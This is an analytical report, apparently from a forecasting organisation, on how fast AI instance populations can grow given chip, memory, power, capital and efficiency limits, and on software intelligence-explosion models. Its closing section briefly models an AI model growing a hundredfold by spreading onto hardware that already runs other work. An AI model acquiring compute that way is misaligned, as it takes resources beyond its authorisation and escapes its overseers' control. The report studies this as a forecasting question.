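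TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and to 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025. Expansion takes months rather than years, but growth slowed from about 2.6-fold in 2024 to 1.9-fold in 2025. Allowing for the eight weeks between packaging and shipment, the capacity available for 2025's chips was a little over twice that for 2024's. The computing power sold grew 2.7-fold, and the difference, roughly 25 per cent, probably came from fitting more computing power onto each wafer.

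Micron, one of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Chip makers have to buy the memory at least eight weeks before a chip ships. By May 2026, memory had risen to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that share, a 50 per cent rise in the price of memory would add nearly a third to the cost of the components. Newer chips also carry more memory, so scarcity doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is consistent with the assumption behind Li and Bye's forecast of agent numbers that memory will limit chip production through 2027.

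Memory is a particularly difficult bottleneck for the growth of AI populations because, as SemiAnalysis notes, long contexts already strain it. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the number of chips that can be made. If designers respond by putting less HBM on each chip, each chip can also run fewer long-context instances.

### Buildings and electricity

Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and permits. In August 2024 the largest had 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built, had 100,000 in September and 200,000 by the following February, and Epoch AI reports that the record has kept doubling about every seven months since then. The largest known site in one of its later summaries, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, uses about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

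A developer can evidently add 100,000 H100-equivalents to a site in less than half a year. But records at single sites reflect the concentration of hardware as much as its supply. The stock was about 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, up from 16.5 million the previous September, and the industry was selling about 30 million a year. Housing a year's sales would take more than forty sites the size of New Carlisle, or many more smaller ones.

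If construction falls behind, chips wait in warehouses. A constant delay makes the working stock smaller but doesn't change its growth rate. If the total stock of chips sold grows 2.6-fold a year and each chip waits three months, the working stock is about a fifth smaller than the total but still grows 2.6-fold a year. Growth slows only while the delay is getting longer. If the wait rose from three months to six over a year, the working stock would gain only nine months' worth of growth that year, or 2.05-fold.

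Electricity is a likely cause of such delays. In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's use.

Demand for power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because chips have improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI's summary, their power requirements doubled every year, so performance per watt improved by about 25 per cent a year. If the capacity of the whole stock of hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at 25 per cent a year, power use grows 2.1-fold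 a year. At that rate, 10 gigawatts in January 2026 would become about 400 gigawatts five years later, eighty times what New York City uses. The power industry is unlikely to build that much in the time, so either efficiency has to improve much faster or growth has to slow before then.

The latest chips don't clearly use power more efficiently. Going by the power ratings in Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 needs about 1,270 watts for each H100-equivalent, an H100 needs 700 and a B200 needs 475. The newer B300 needs 554, because it has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but a higher power rating. It also has more memory, so it compares much better when measured by the number of agents it can run with the same power. NVIDIA claims that a GB300 rack runs up to twenty times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s do. That result is for one model at a particular speed, but it means that an owner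 with a fixed supply of electricity could run many more agents by replacing old chips. As with other gains from a new generation of chips, this increase happens once per replacement.

### Capital

Sales of computing power have grown because buyers are spending more and because each dollar buys more computing power. By Epoch AI's price estimates, buyers spent about $29 billion on AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and $51 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a 1.8-fold increase. The computing power they bought rose 2.9-fold, so a dollar bought 1.6 times as much. Most of that improvement came with Blackwell. An H100 cost about $25,000, while a B200 cost about $37,000 and did the work of 2.5 H100s, which is less than $15,000 per H100 of computing power.

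Chips account for only part of the capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres. That expenditure has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, growing by nearly 60 per cent a year, according to the 1 June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI expected the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake their operating cash flow (the money their businesses bring in) in the third quarter of 2026.

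A company that builds data centres out of its own earnings has to convince its board. Once the earnings are not enough, it can keep building, but it has to run down its savings, borrow, or sell shares, and lenders will want to see that customers pay for the capacity. This spending is already large relative to the economy. Epoch AI cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 per cent of total growth.

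Higher spending also takes time to increase the supply of chips. When memory and packaging plants are at full capacity, a bigger budget mostly raises the price of their output, and the extra chips come only after more plants are built.

### Supply and demand for tokens

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce, for a fixed model and context length, was growing 3.4-fold a year. It based this on annual growth of 3.4-fold in the chips' total arithmetic capacity and 4.1-fold in their total memory bandwidth. In the long run, the slower of the two limits growth in token output. Epoch AI found minimal difference when it modelled short and long requests separately. Whether investors keep funding this growth depends on demand.

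The 3.4 figure may now be too high for short requests, since the arithmetic speed of the chip stock grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. It looks too low for agents with long cached contexts, because Epoch AI's token model assumes that chips reprocess the whole context for every request.

Only proxies are available for demand. Google claimed to be processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had been growing around tenfold a year, a growth rate r of 2.3 per year.

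Demand is growing faster than supply, but supply still appears to be much larger. Most of those 5 billion tokens are input. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, as Epoch AI assumed for Google, they include about 570 million output tokens a second. At that ratio, the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, which is 35 times as many. With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in 3.3 years.

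Demand from coding agents could reach the limit of supply much sooner. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to around a million output tokens per employee per day. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 30 million people work as software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47 per cent of developers said they used AI daily. If all the daily users used tokens at the Meta or Apple rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the same Blackwell racks could supply 500 million a second. At the same growth rates, the low estimate of demand would reach supply in about ten months, and the high estimate is already eight times as large as supply.

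Epoch AI acknowledges that these proxies are weak. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing the tokens are, or how much of the growth comes from longer inputs. The calculation for engineers also assumes that an employer would pay for every engineer to use AI as much as the heaviest users do.

More recent evidence points to faster growth, at least among people who build AI. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62 per cent from September, and that usage at the 90th percentile rose 105 per cent to $23,000. Doubling every month would be a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so this growth cannot last long. OpenAI's researchers also don't pay list prices out of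 their own budgets, so their usage is a poor guide to what customers would buy.

### What a shortage does to the number of instances

When demand grows faster than supply, the price rises until customers want no more than the chips can produce. How far depends on how sensitive customers are to it. Suppose that a 1 per cent price rise cuts the quantity they want by ε per cent. If demand at constant prices grows tenfold in a year and supply 3.4-fold, the price has to rise by a factor of

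(10/3.4)^(1/ε)

The price almost triples in a year if ε = 1 and rises by about 70 per cent if ε = 2. Companies can also ration without raising prices. Anthropic, for example, has cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times.

The population of instances is as large as the hardware allows. If another million people want a coding agent, the population does not grow, because each new session takes capacity that somebody else would have used. However fast demand rises, the population grows only as fast as the hardware supply, and price determines which tasks get the instances. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go to the most valuable uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

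The effect of that move is already visible in the token counts. Google and Exponential View counted tokens that servers processed, so the tenfold growth is in work the hardware did, not just in demand. Growth in hardware accounts for about 1.2 of the r of 2.3. The remaining 1.1, a factor of almost three a year, must come from other sources, such as models that need less compute per token, better software, contexts that the server reuses, or chips that had been idle or doing other work. Prices fit this as well. GPT-4o cost four to six times less than GPT-4 had at launch, which would be strange if only the number of chips were changing.

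If AI companies' revenues fall as far short of the new capacity as Li and Bye's figures imply, the growth of the AI population could come to depend on what people are willing to pay for instead of on the supply of chips.

### How steady the growth is likely to be

For the next year or so, the growth of the stock is easier to predict than the growth of sales. In mid-2026, chips were selling fast enough to nearly double the stock within a year, even if sales stopped growing. The table starts from a stock of 33 million H100-equivalents and sales of 30 million a year, and ignores scrapping.

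| Growth of yearly sales | Stock growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (trend since 2022) | 2.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 3.2-fold | 28-fold |
| 2.5-fold (trend since 2024) | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 7-fold |
| None | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold |

The 1.6-fold row shows growth if buyers stopped increasing their budgets and chips kept improving as they did between 2024 and 2025. The rows differ by less than a factor of 1.5 in the first year, but by more than a factor of seven after three years. An r of about 0.9 for computing power is therefore a good assumption for 2027 and a weak one for 2030.

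Financing seems most likely to cause a slowdown in the near term, because spending has to rise by more than half every year to continue the trend, and the largest buyers are running out of cash flow to pay for it. A memory shortage could also slow growth if memory producers expand more slowly than chip packagers did. Power is a slower constraint, but it gets tighter with every doubling and is the hardest of the three to solve with money alone.

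Policy has so far affected where the hardware goes more than how much of it there is. Sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, fell from 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 17,000 in the third, after the US government tightened those rules in April. But H20s had made up only 2 per cent of the computing power sold in the first quarter, and world sales rose by 43 per cent over the same six months. A policy that restricted data centres in the United States would affect much more of the supply, since Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there.

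Growth could also be faster. The 2.5-fold trend predates Nvidia's Rubin sales, and TPUs give buyers a second large source of chips, although they compete with Nvidia's chips for the same memory. More investment would speed up growth once new plants open.

If robots and AI systems designed and built factories, data centres and power stations, expansion that now takes years might take months, but wafers would still need time in the factory. In the model in which instances pay for their own hardware, the growth rate r is (ln B)/τ, where B is how many times larger the next generation of hardware is and τ is the delay. If B = 2 and the only delay is the 16 weeks between a logic die and a finished chip, r is 2.25 per year, or about 9.5-fold growth a year. This assumes that the chip factory already exists and that finished chips go straight into a completed building with power. This growth rate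 is more than twice the present rate for computing power, but still about 24,000 times slower than copying a model over a 10 Gb/s link.

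## Running more instances on the same hardware

A population of AI instances can grow without new chips if each instance needs less hardware. In N = φC/c, c is the inference capacity that one instance occupies, so halving c doubles N. Halving c every year adds 0.69 to the growth rate r. Developers lower c by improving the model or the software that serves it. Gains from better chips count toward C instead, because an owner has to buy and install the chips.

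### What each improvement saves

Each instance uses computing power, memory bandwidth and space in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most improvements save one or two of these, and they make room for more instances only if they save the one that runs out first.

Halving the number of weights in a model usually halves the arithmetic for each token, the memory the weights take up and the weight data that the chips read at each step. Developers get small models to match older large ones by training them for longer, on better data, or through distillation, which means training them on the output of a larger model. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, fewer than the 500 billion that Davidson inferred for GPT-4. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 needs between 1.7 and 10 times less arithmetic per token than GPT-4, even though it is much more capable.

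Sparse models contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token, which takes 44 billion FLOP according to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026). Using all the weights would take 470 billion, nearly eleven times as much. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its weights for every token could reach the same ability with fewer weights. Sparsity doesn't save memory, because all 235 billion weights have to stay in HBM, where the model could use any of them for the next token.

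Storing each weight at lower numerical precision, meaning in fewer bits, leaves more memory for contexts. The gain is larger on machines where the weights take up more of the memory. A server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 GB of HBM. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it doesn't fit. At 8 bits it leaves 128 GB, enough for about 14 contexts of 262,000 tokens if the cache is as compact as Kimi K2.6's. At 4 bits it leaves 628 GB, enough for about 68. Going from 8 bits to 4 gives a GB200 rack only 4 per cent more room for contexts, because the weights take up little of its 13.4 TB even at 8 bits.

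Developers have also used up most of the savings from lower precision. Going from 4 bits to 1 could shrink the weights by another factor of four at most, and coarse rounding damages a model's output. Part of the gain from lower precision also comes from the chips, since Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while an H200 can only store them. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that Epoch AI's inference index takes this into account, so the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity already includes it.

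For long contexts, the KV cache matters most. The number of contexts that fit in memory is

n = (M − W) / kL

where M is the server's memory, W the size of the weights, k the cache per token and L the number of tokens in each context. Model designers have reduced k by letting parts of the attention calculation share keys and values, or by storing a compressed version and expanding it when the model needs it. Serving software can also store the cache in fewer bits. The number of contexts rises in inverse proportion to k. At 1.25 megabytes per token, the figure implied by Dean's 2025 forecast, the H200 server would hold one context instead of 68.

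Speculative decoding saves bandwidth but costs extra arithmetic. Suppose that the small model drafts four tokens, and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing the large model's check if the ones before it passed. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first failure and adds one of its own, so each pass produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4 tokens.

With speculative decoding, each reading of the weights yields 3.4 tokens per instance instead of one. But the large model processes five tokens for every 3.4 it keeps, so each token kept takes about 50 per cent more arithmetic. A server with spare arithmetic capacity can therefore run more instances. On a rack full of short-context sessions, where arithmetic is already the limit, speculative decoding would reduce the number of instances.

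Multiplying these savings together would therefore greatly overstate the fall in c. For instance, sparsity doesn't help a server that has run out of memory. The combined effect has to be estimated from measurements of whole systems over several years, and the longest such record is of prices.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI. For each score, Epoch AI identified the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting both the number of tokens used and the price per token. The five benchmarks cover competition mathematics, research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), chess puzzles and puzzles from an undisclosed game, according to Pplware's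 *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study.

An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for guessing, at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score falls 7- to 10-fold a year in games and 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics. They also found that this cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later.

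None of these figures is the rate at which c falls. The price of a task is roughly the product of four things:

price = tokens per task × hardware per token × cost of hardware × seller's markup

Hardware per token here means the chip time needed to process one token. At a fixed speed, c depends only on hardware per token. Cheaper chips reduce the price of a task but don't let an existing chip run more instances. Neither does a lower markup, or investors' money, which can push the price below cost. If a model needs half as many tokens for a task, each instance finishes sooner and can start another, so the same number of instances does more work.

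Prices can also be a poor guide to hardware use at a single moment. *LLM-as-Jev* reports that the hosting company Fireworks charges the same $0.20 per million tokens for most models of between 4 and 16 billion weights, although the largest need four times as much arithmetic as the smallest. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), an H100 that received one request a second cost $15.25 per million tokens, 17.5 times the cost at full load. The lightly loaded chip has plenty of room for other instances, but its owner still pays for the whole chip.

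Better chips account for part of the 13-fold fall. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves an 8.7-fold fall a year from everything else. Some of that probably comes from shrinking markups, because the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye suggest this as a reason for the fast early fall, though according to Pplware the study did not test it. Most of the premium should be gone after two years, when the yearly fall is 4.7-fold. Dividing that by 1.49 leaves a 3.2-fold fall a year from causes other than better chips.

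Gundlach and colleagues got almost the same number by a different method. They looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, so that competition between hosts would keep markups low, and divided out the improvement in chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as 3.22-fold a year at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with an estimate that training compute for a fixed performance halves about every eight months (2.8-fold a year) and with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold. The eight-month figure concerns training, so the agreement means less than it seems to. Gundlach's figure is the closest to a fall in c, although it would also include any fall in the tokens needed per question.

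### Slower falls across the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, reports a much slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year (0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.11 to 0.89). Individual models hardly got cheaper. Almost all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and half of it occurred in two months, February and September 2025.

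Zhu's index covers models at every level of price and ability, while Epoch AI tracks the price paid by a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. Real customers switch less often. Zhu's slower figure may be more accurate for a population spread over many models, but it too reflects markups as well as hardware costs. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Chips were scarce then, so sellers may have had little reason to cut prices even if each instance was using less hardware.

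Zhu did not establish a decline in the price of a completed task once quality is held constant. This doesn't contradict the 13-fold figure. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier of cheapest models. Zhu says the series cannot be used to test Epoch AI's result.

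Both studies may overstate the decline. If test questions leak into training data, or developers train specifically for the tests, a cheap model can match an expensive one's score without being as useful. When Zhu removed six benchmarks with signs of this problem, his estimate of the decline dropped by 0.40 to 0.51 a year under two of three statistical treatments. A fall in c of about threefold a year therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for tasks like those in the benchmarks, but it is probably too high for work that is hard to test.

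### Why the newest models may need more

Developers can use an efficiency gain to run the same ability more cheaply or to run a larger model at the old cost. Frontier companies have often chosen the larger model. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as Kimi K2.6. At 4 bits each, K3's weights take up 1,400 GB, which is too much for the H200 server that could hold 68 long contexts for K2.6.

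Contexts have lengthened too. In the formula for n, doubling the context length doubles the memory it uses, so going from 128,000 to 262,000 tokens roughly halves the number of instances on a server whose memory is full. Agents also write far more. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that a task in one set of tests cost $3.14 with Claude Fable 5 and $3.69 with its successor, Fable 5.1. The cost rose even though Anthropic had cut the price of storing context by 75 per cent, because answers and reasoning became longer and more expensive.

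Extra tokens affect c only indirectly. At the same speed, a task with ten times as many tokens keeps an instance busy ten times as long, so the chips run the same number of instances but finish fewer tasks a day. However, the tokens stay in the context as the agent works, and a longer context takes more hardware.

Costs can therefore fall for the cheapest models while rising for the most capable. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested general AI models on robot tasks over the summer of 2026. On trend, the cost per completed step halved every 23 days, but the fastest system, a version of GPT-6 Astra, cost $4.51 per step, 38 per cent more than the next most expensive. Epoch AI's estimates for the chips shipped through 2027 show a similar contrast. Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, gives an estimate of 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, compared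 with the 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so each Fable agent would need 32 to 63 times as much hardware.

### Two growth rates from the same chips

If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of computing power have since 2024, and a population keeps the same share of it, the population's growth rate is 0.92 (ln 2.5) a year minus the growth rate of c.

If every instance has to reach a fixed level of ability, and c falls 3.22-fold a year, then r is 0.92 + 1.17 = 2.09, so the population grows eightfold a year and doubles every four months. Across Gundlach's interval for c, growth ranges from 3.9-fold to 17-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's 13-fold price decline instead would give 32-fold growth, but that would count better chips twice and treat lower markups as extra hardware.

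If a population always runs the current best model, c has to change as that model does. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute, or 2.2-fold a year. If hardware per instance grew as fast as the number of weights, r would be only 0.11.

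| Population | Change in c per year | r (per year) | Growth per year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ability | Falls 3.2-fold | 2.09 | 8-fold | 520-fold |
| Best model, same hardware per instance | None | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Best model, size follows Chinchilla | Rises 2.2-fold | 0.11 | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |

The last row is pessimistic because it leaves out improvements in serving, and because the weights used per token may well have fallen between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Longer contexts have the opposite effect, reducing the number of instances the same hardware can run. For the best models, it seems sensible to assume that the number of instances grows about as fast as the hardware, with an error of perhaps twofold a year in either direction.

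Faster hardware growth would raise every row by the same factor, so the ratios between rows would not change. With the 4.6-fold growth that Li found for agent capacity, the first row would become about 15-fold a year and the last twofold. A forecast of "the AI population" therefore has to specify whether it counts instances that can do a given job or instances of the best model available. In the replacement model described at the start, this choice can matter more than any remaining uncertainty about chip production.

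### Growth from better software alone

The efficiency gains so far have come mostly from human researchers. If AI systems could do that research, each gain would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could find the next gain sooner. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argue that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Because improving software doesn't require building factories, this growth could be faster than any growth that depends on making chips.

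Whether the growth would keep accelerating depends on two opposing forces. More researchers speed up progress, but each further gain is harder to find. In a standard form of the model, with fixed hardware and N automated researchers,

(1/N) dN/dt = A·N^(λ − β)

where A is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β how quickly the gains get harder. If λ equals β, the population grows exponentially. If λ is larger by 0.3, each doubling takes 19 per cent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of six months, N would reach infinity after about 32 months, which means that something outside the model would have to stop it. If λ is smaller than β by 0.3, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last and the growth gradually fades.

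Past growth rates give a rough estimate of the ratio λ/β. If efficiency grew at a steady rate e while research input grew at a rate h, the two effects must have balanced, so λh = βe and the ratio is e/h. Growth accelerates if the ratio exceeds 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth in AI companies' headcount of about 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT, which gives an h of 0.88. With Gundlach's estimate of 1.17 for e, the ratio is 1.3, which supports Davidson and Eth's view, but the interval for e allows ratios from 0.5 to 2.2.

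The answer also depends on what counts as research input. Frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.61. If experiments grew equally fast and mattered more than headcount, the ratio would be 0.73, and growth on fixed hardware would slow.

### The need for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and on fixed hardware, running experiments leaves fewer chips to run researchers. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In a simple model, researchers and compute start out equally important, and the number of researchers then grows without limit while compute stays the same. Research becomes at most twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, and at most 16 times as fast if it is 0.8. With an elasticity of 1 there is no maximum, and a million times as many researchers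 make progress a thousand times as fast.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calls this objection one of the strongest, but concludes there is still a good chance that compute wouldn't slow the process until its late stages. In support of this view, more efficient training methods also mean that experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments on bad ideas.

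That reply is weaker if a method has to be tested at full size. Gundlach and colleagues studied the sources of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only a factor of 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year, from changes whose benefit does not. If future gains are similar, researchers on fixed hardware would lose much of what made past progress fast, because they could not keep enlarging their training runs. These numbers are for training, though, and a compressed KV cache or a better serving program saves hardware at any scale.

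### The limits of working in parallel

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) makes a separate objection that would apply even if compute were plentiful. Two factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this parallelisation technology, and gives Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents as an example. Useful research input is then the smaller of the number of researchers and the number the technology can put to use.

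Some steps also have to be done in order. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose that each round of improvement takes two weeks and lets the chips run 10 per cent more instances. The growth rate is then ln 1.1 divided by two weeks, or 2.5 a year, which means the number of instances grows twelvefold each year. The time each round takes limits growth in the same way as the delay in building chips, but it is shorter. More researchers could raise the growth rate only by finding larger gains in each round, while faster chips could shorten the rounds.

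Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, Davidson and Eth's result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, growth still accelerates, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Past data on efficiency and researchers cannot show which case applies, because there were probably too few human researchers for the limit to matter.

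AIs that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. Every new instance can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, and instances can share code and logs without any training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many instances can work together. But identical weights also mean similar biases, so a thousand instances may try the same few ideas. Trammell claims only that forecasters have left out a quantity that could determine whether an explosion happens, not that these limits will prevent or delay one.

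### Evidence that could separate the positions

According to the summary in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way forward. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The time is fixed because gains get harder to find as a project goes on, and that would look like a failure to cooperate. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the useful size of a group can grow.

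The same experiment could test the compute objection if the groups also received different amounts of hardware. Suppose progress stops improving once a group reaches a hundred agents. If giving them more chips for experiments makes it improve again, compute was the limit. If more chips make no difference but better coordination does, Trammell's explanation is right. Small models take little compute to train, though, so even a clear result might not apply to research on the largest models.

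The loop is still incomplete. Epoch AI's benchmark InnovationEval tests whether frontier models can automate AI research, and Stewart's short answer is "not yet". Measuring c itself would give more direct evidence. Every quarter, someone could load the most efficient model that reaches a fixed score onto the same H200 server and count how many agents the server can run. If that number began to rise much faster than threefold a year while the developers' research hardware stayed the same, it would be strong evidence for Davidson and Eth's position.

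## Reassigning, renting and taking hardware that already exists

An AI population can also grow by taking over chips that are running something else. This requires only a decision by whoever controls the chips, not a new factory or a better algorithm, so the population can grow much faster than the stock of chips. This possibility is the most serious objection to equating the growth rate of an AI population with that of hardware. In N = φC/c, the population's share of capacity, φ, rises while C and c stay the same.

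The objection has a limit, because φ can't exceed 1. A model that runs on 1 per cent of the world's inference hardware can grow a hundredfold by spreading to the rest, but only once. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so if the spread takes five years, it adds 0.92 a year to the growth rate r, as much as the recent growth in sales of computing power. If it takes a week, it adds about 240 a year during that week and nothing afterwards.

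### What an owner can switch

An operator that releases a new model can load it onto the racks that ran the old one. Copying could finish within hours, but operators have good reason to go more slowly, so that they can catch faults before most customers encounter them. If an operator moves 1 per cent of its servers to the new model on the first day and doubles the total moved every day, the new model takes over the fleet in about a week, growing at an r of roughly 250 a year. If both models need the same hardware per instance, the total population doesn't change.

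Moving chips from training to inference raises the total number of instances that can run. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Switching the research share to inference would have at most doubled the number of instances, and would have stopped work on the next model. The gain would probably have been smaller, because reinforcement learning already runs many instances on research chips.

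Developers can't reassign every chip that runs their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and the developer may have no say in how else those machines are used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this hosted inference made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. For OpenAI, it could have added as much as 25 per cent to the computing power of the company's own fleet.

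### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

Most AI chips run something other than the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, depending on how long chips take to install. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but only 16 million would have been running if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six. The rest of the running chips probably ran smaller developers' models, image and video generators, scientific models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for people's feeds.

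In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five largest developers. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Share of the world's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
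| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five together had about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, and Google rents chips to customers.

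These shares have been rising, though more slowly than the growth of the companies suggests. OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025, from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. Over the same period, allowing a quarter for installation, the world's stock grew 3.3-fold, so OpenAI's share rose only from about 8 per cent to 11 per cent. Measured in logarithms, the larger share accounts for about a fifth of OpenAI's growth (0.31 of 1.51), and the growth of the world's stock accounts for the rest.

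Anthropic has probably grown faster than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, its spending on computing is rising fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal required no new chips, but xAI lost the use of all the hardware Anthropic gained.

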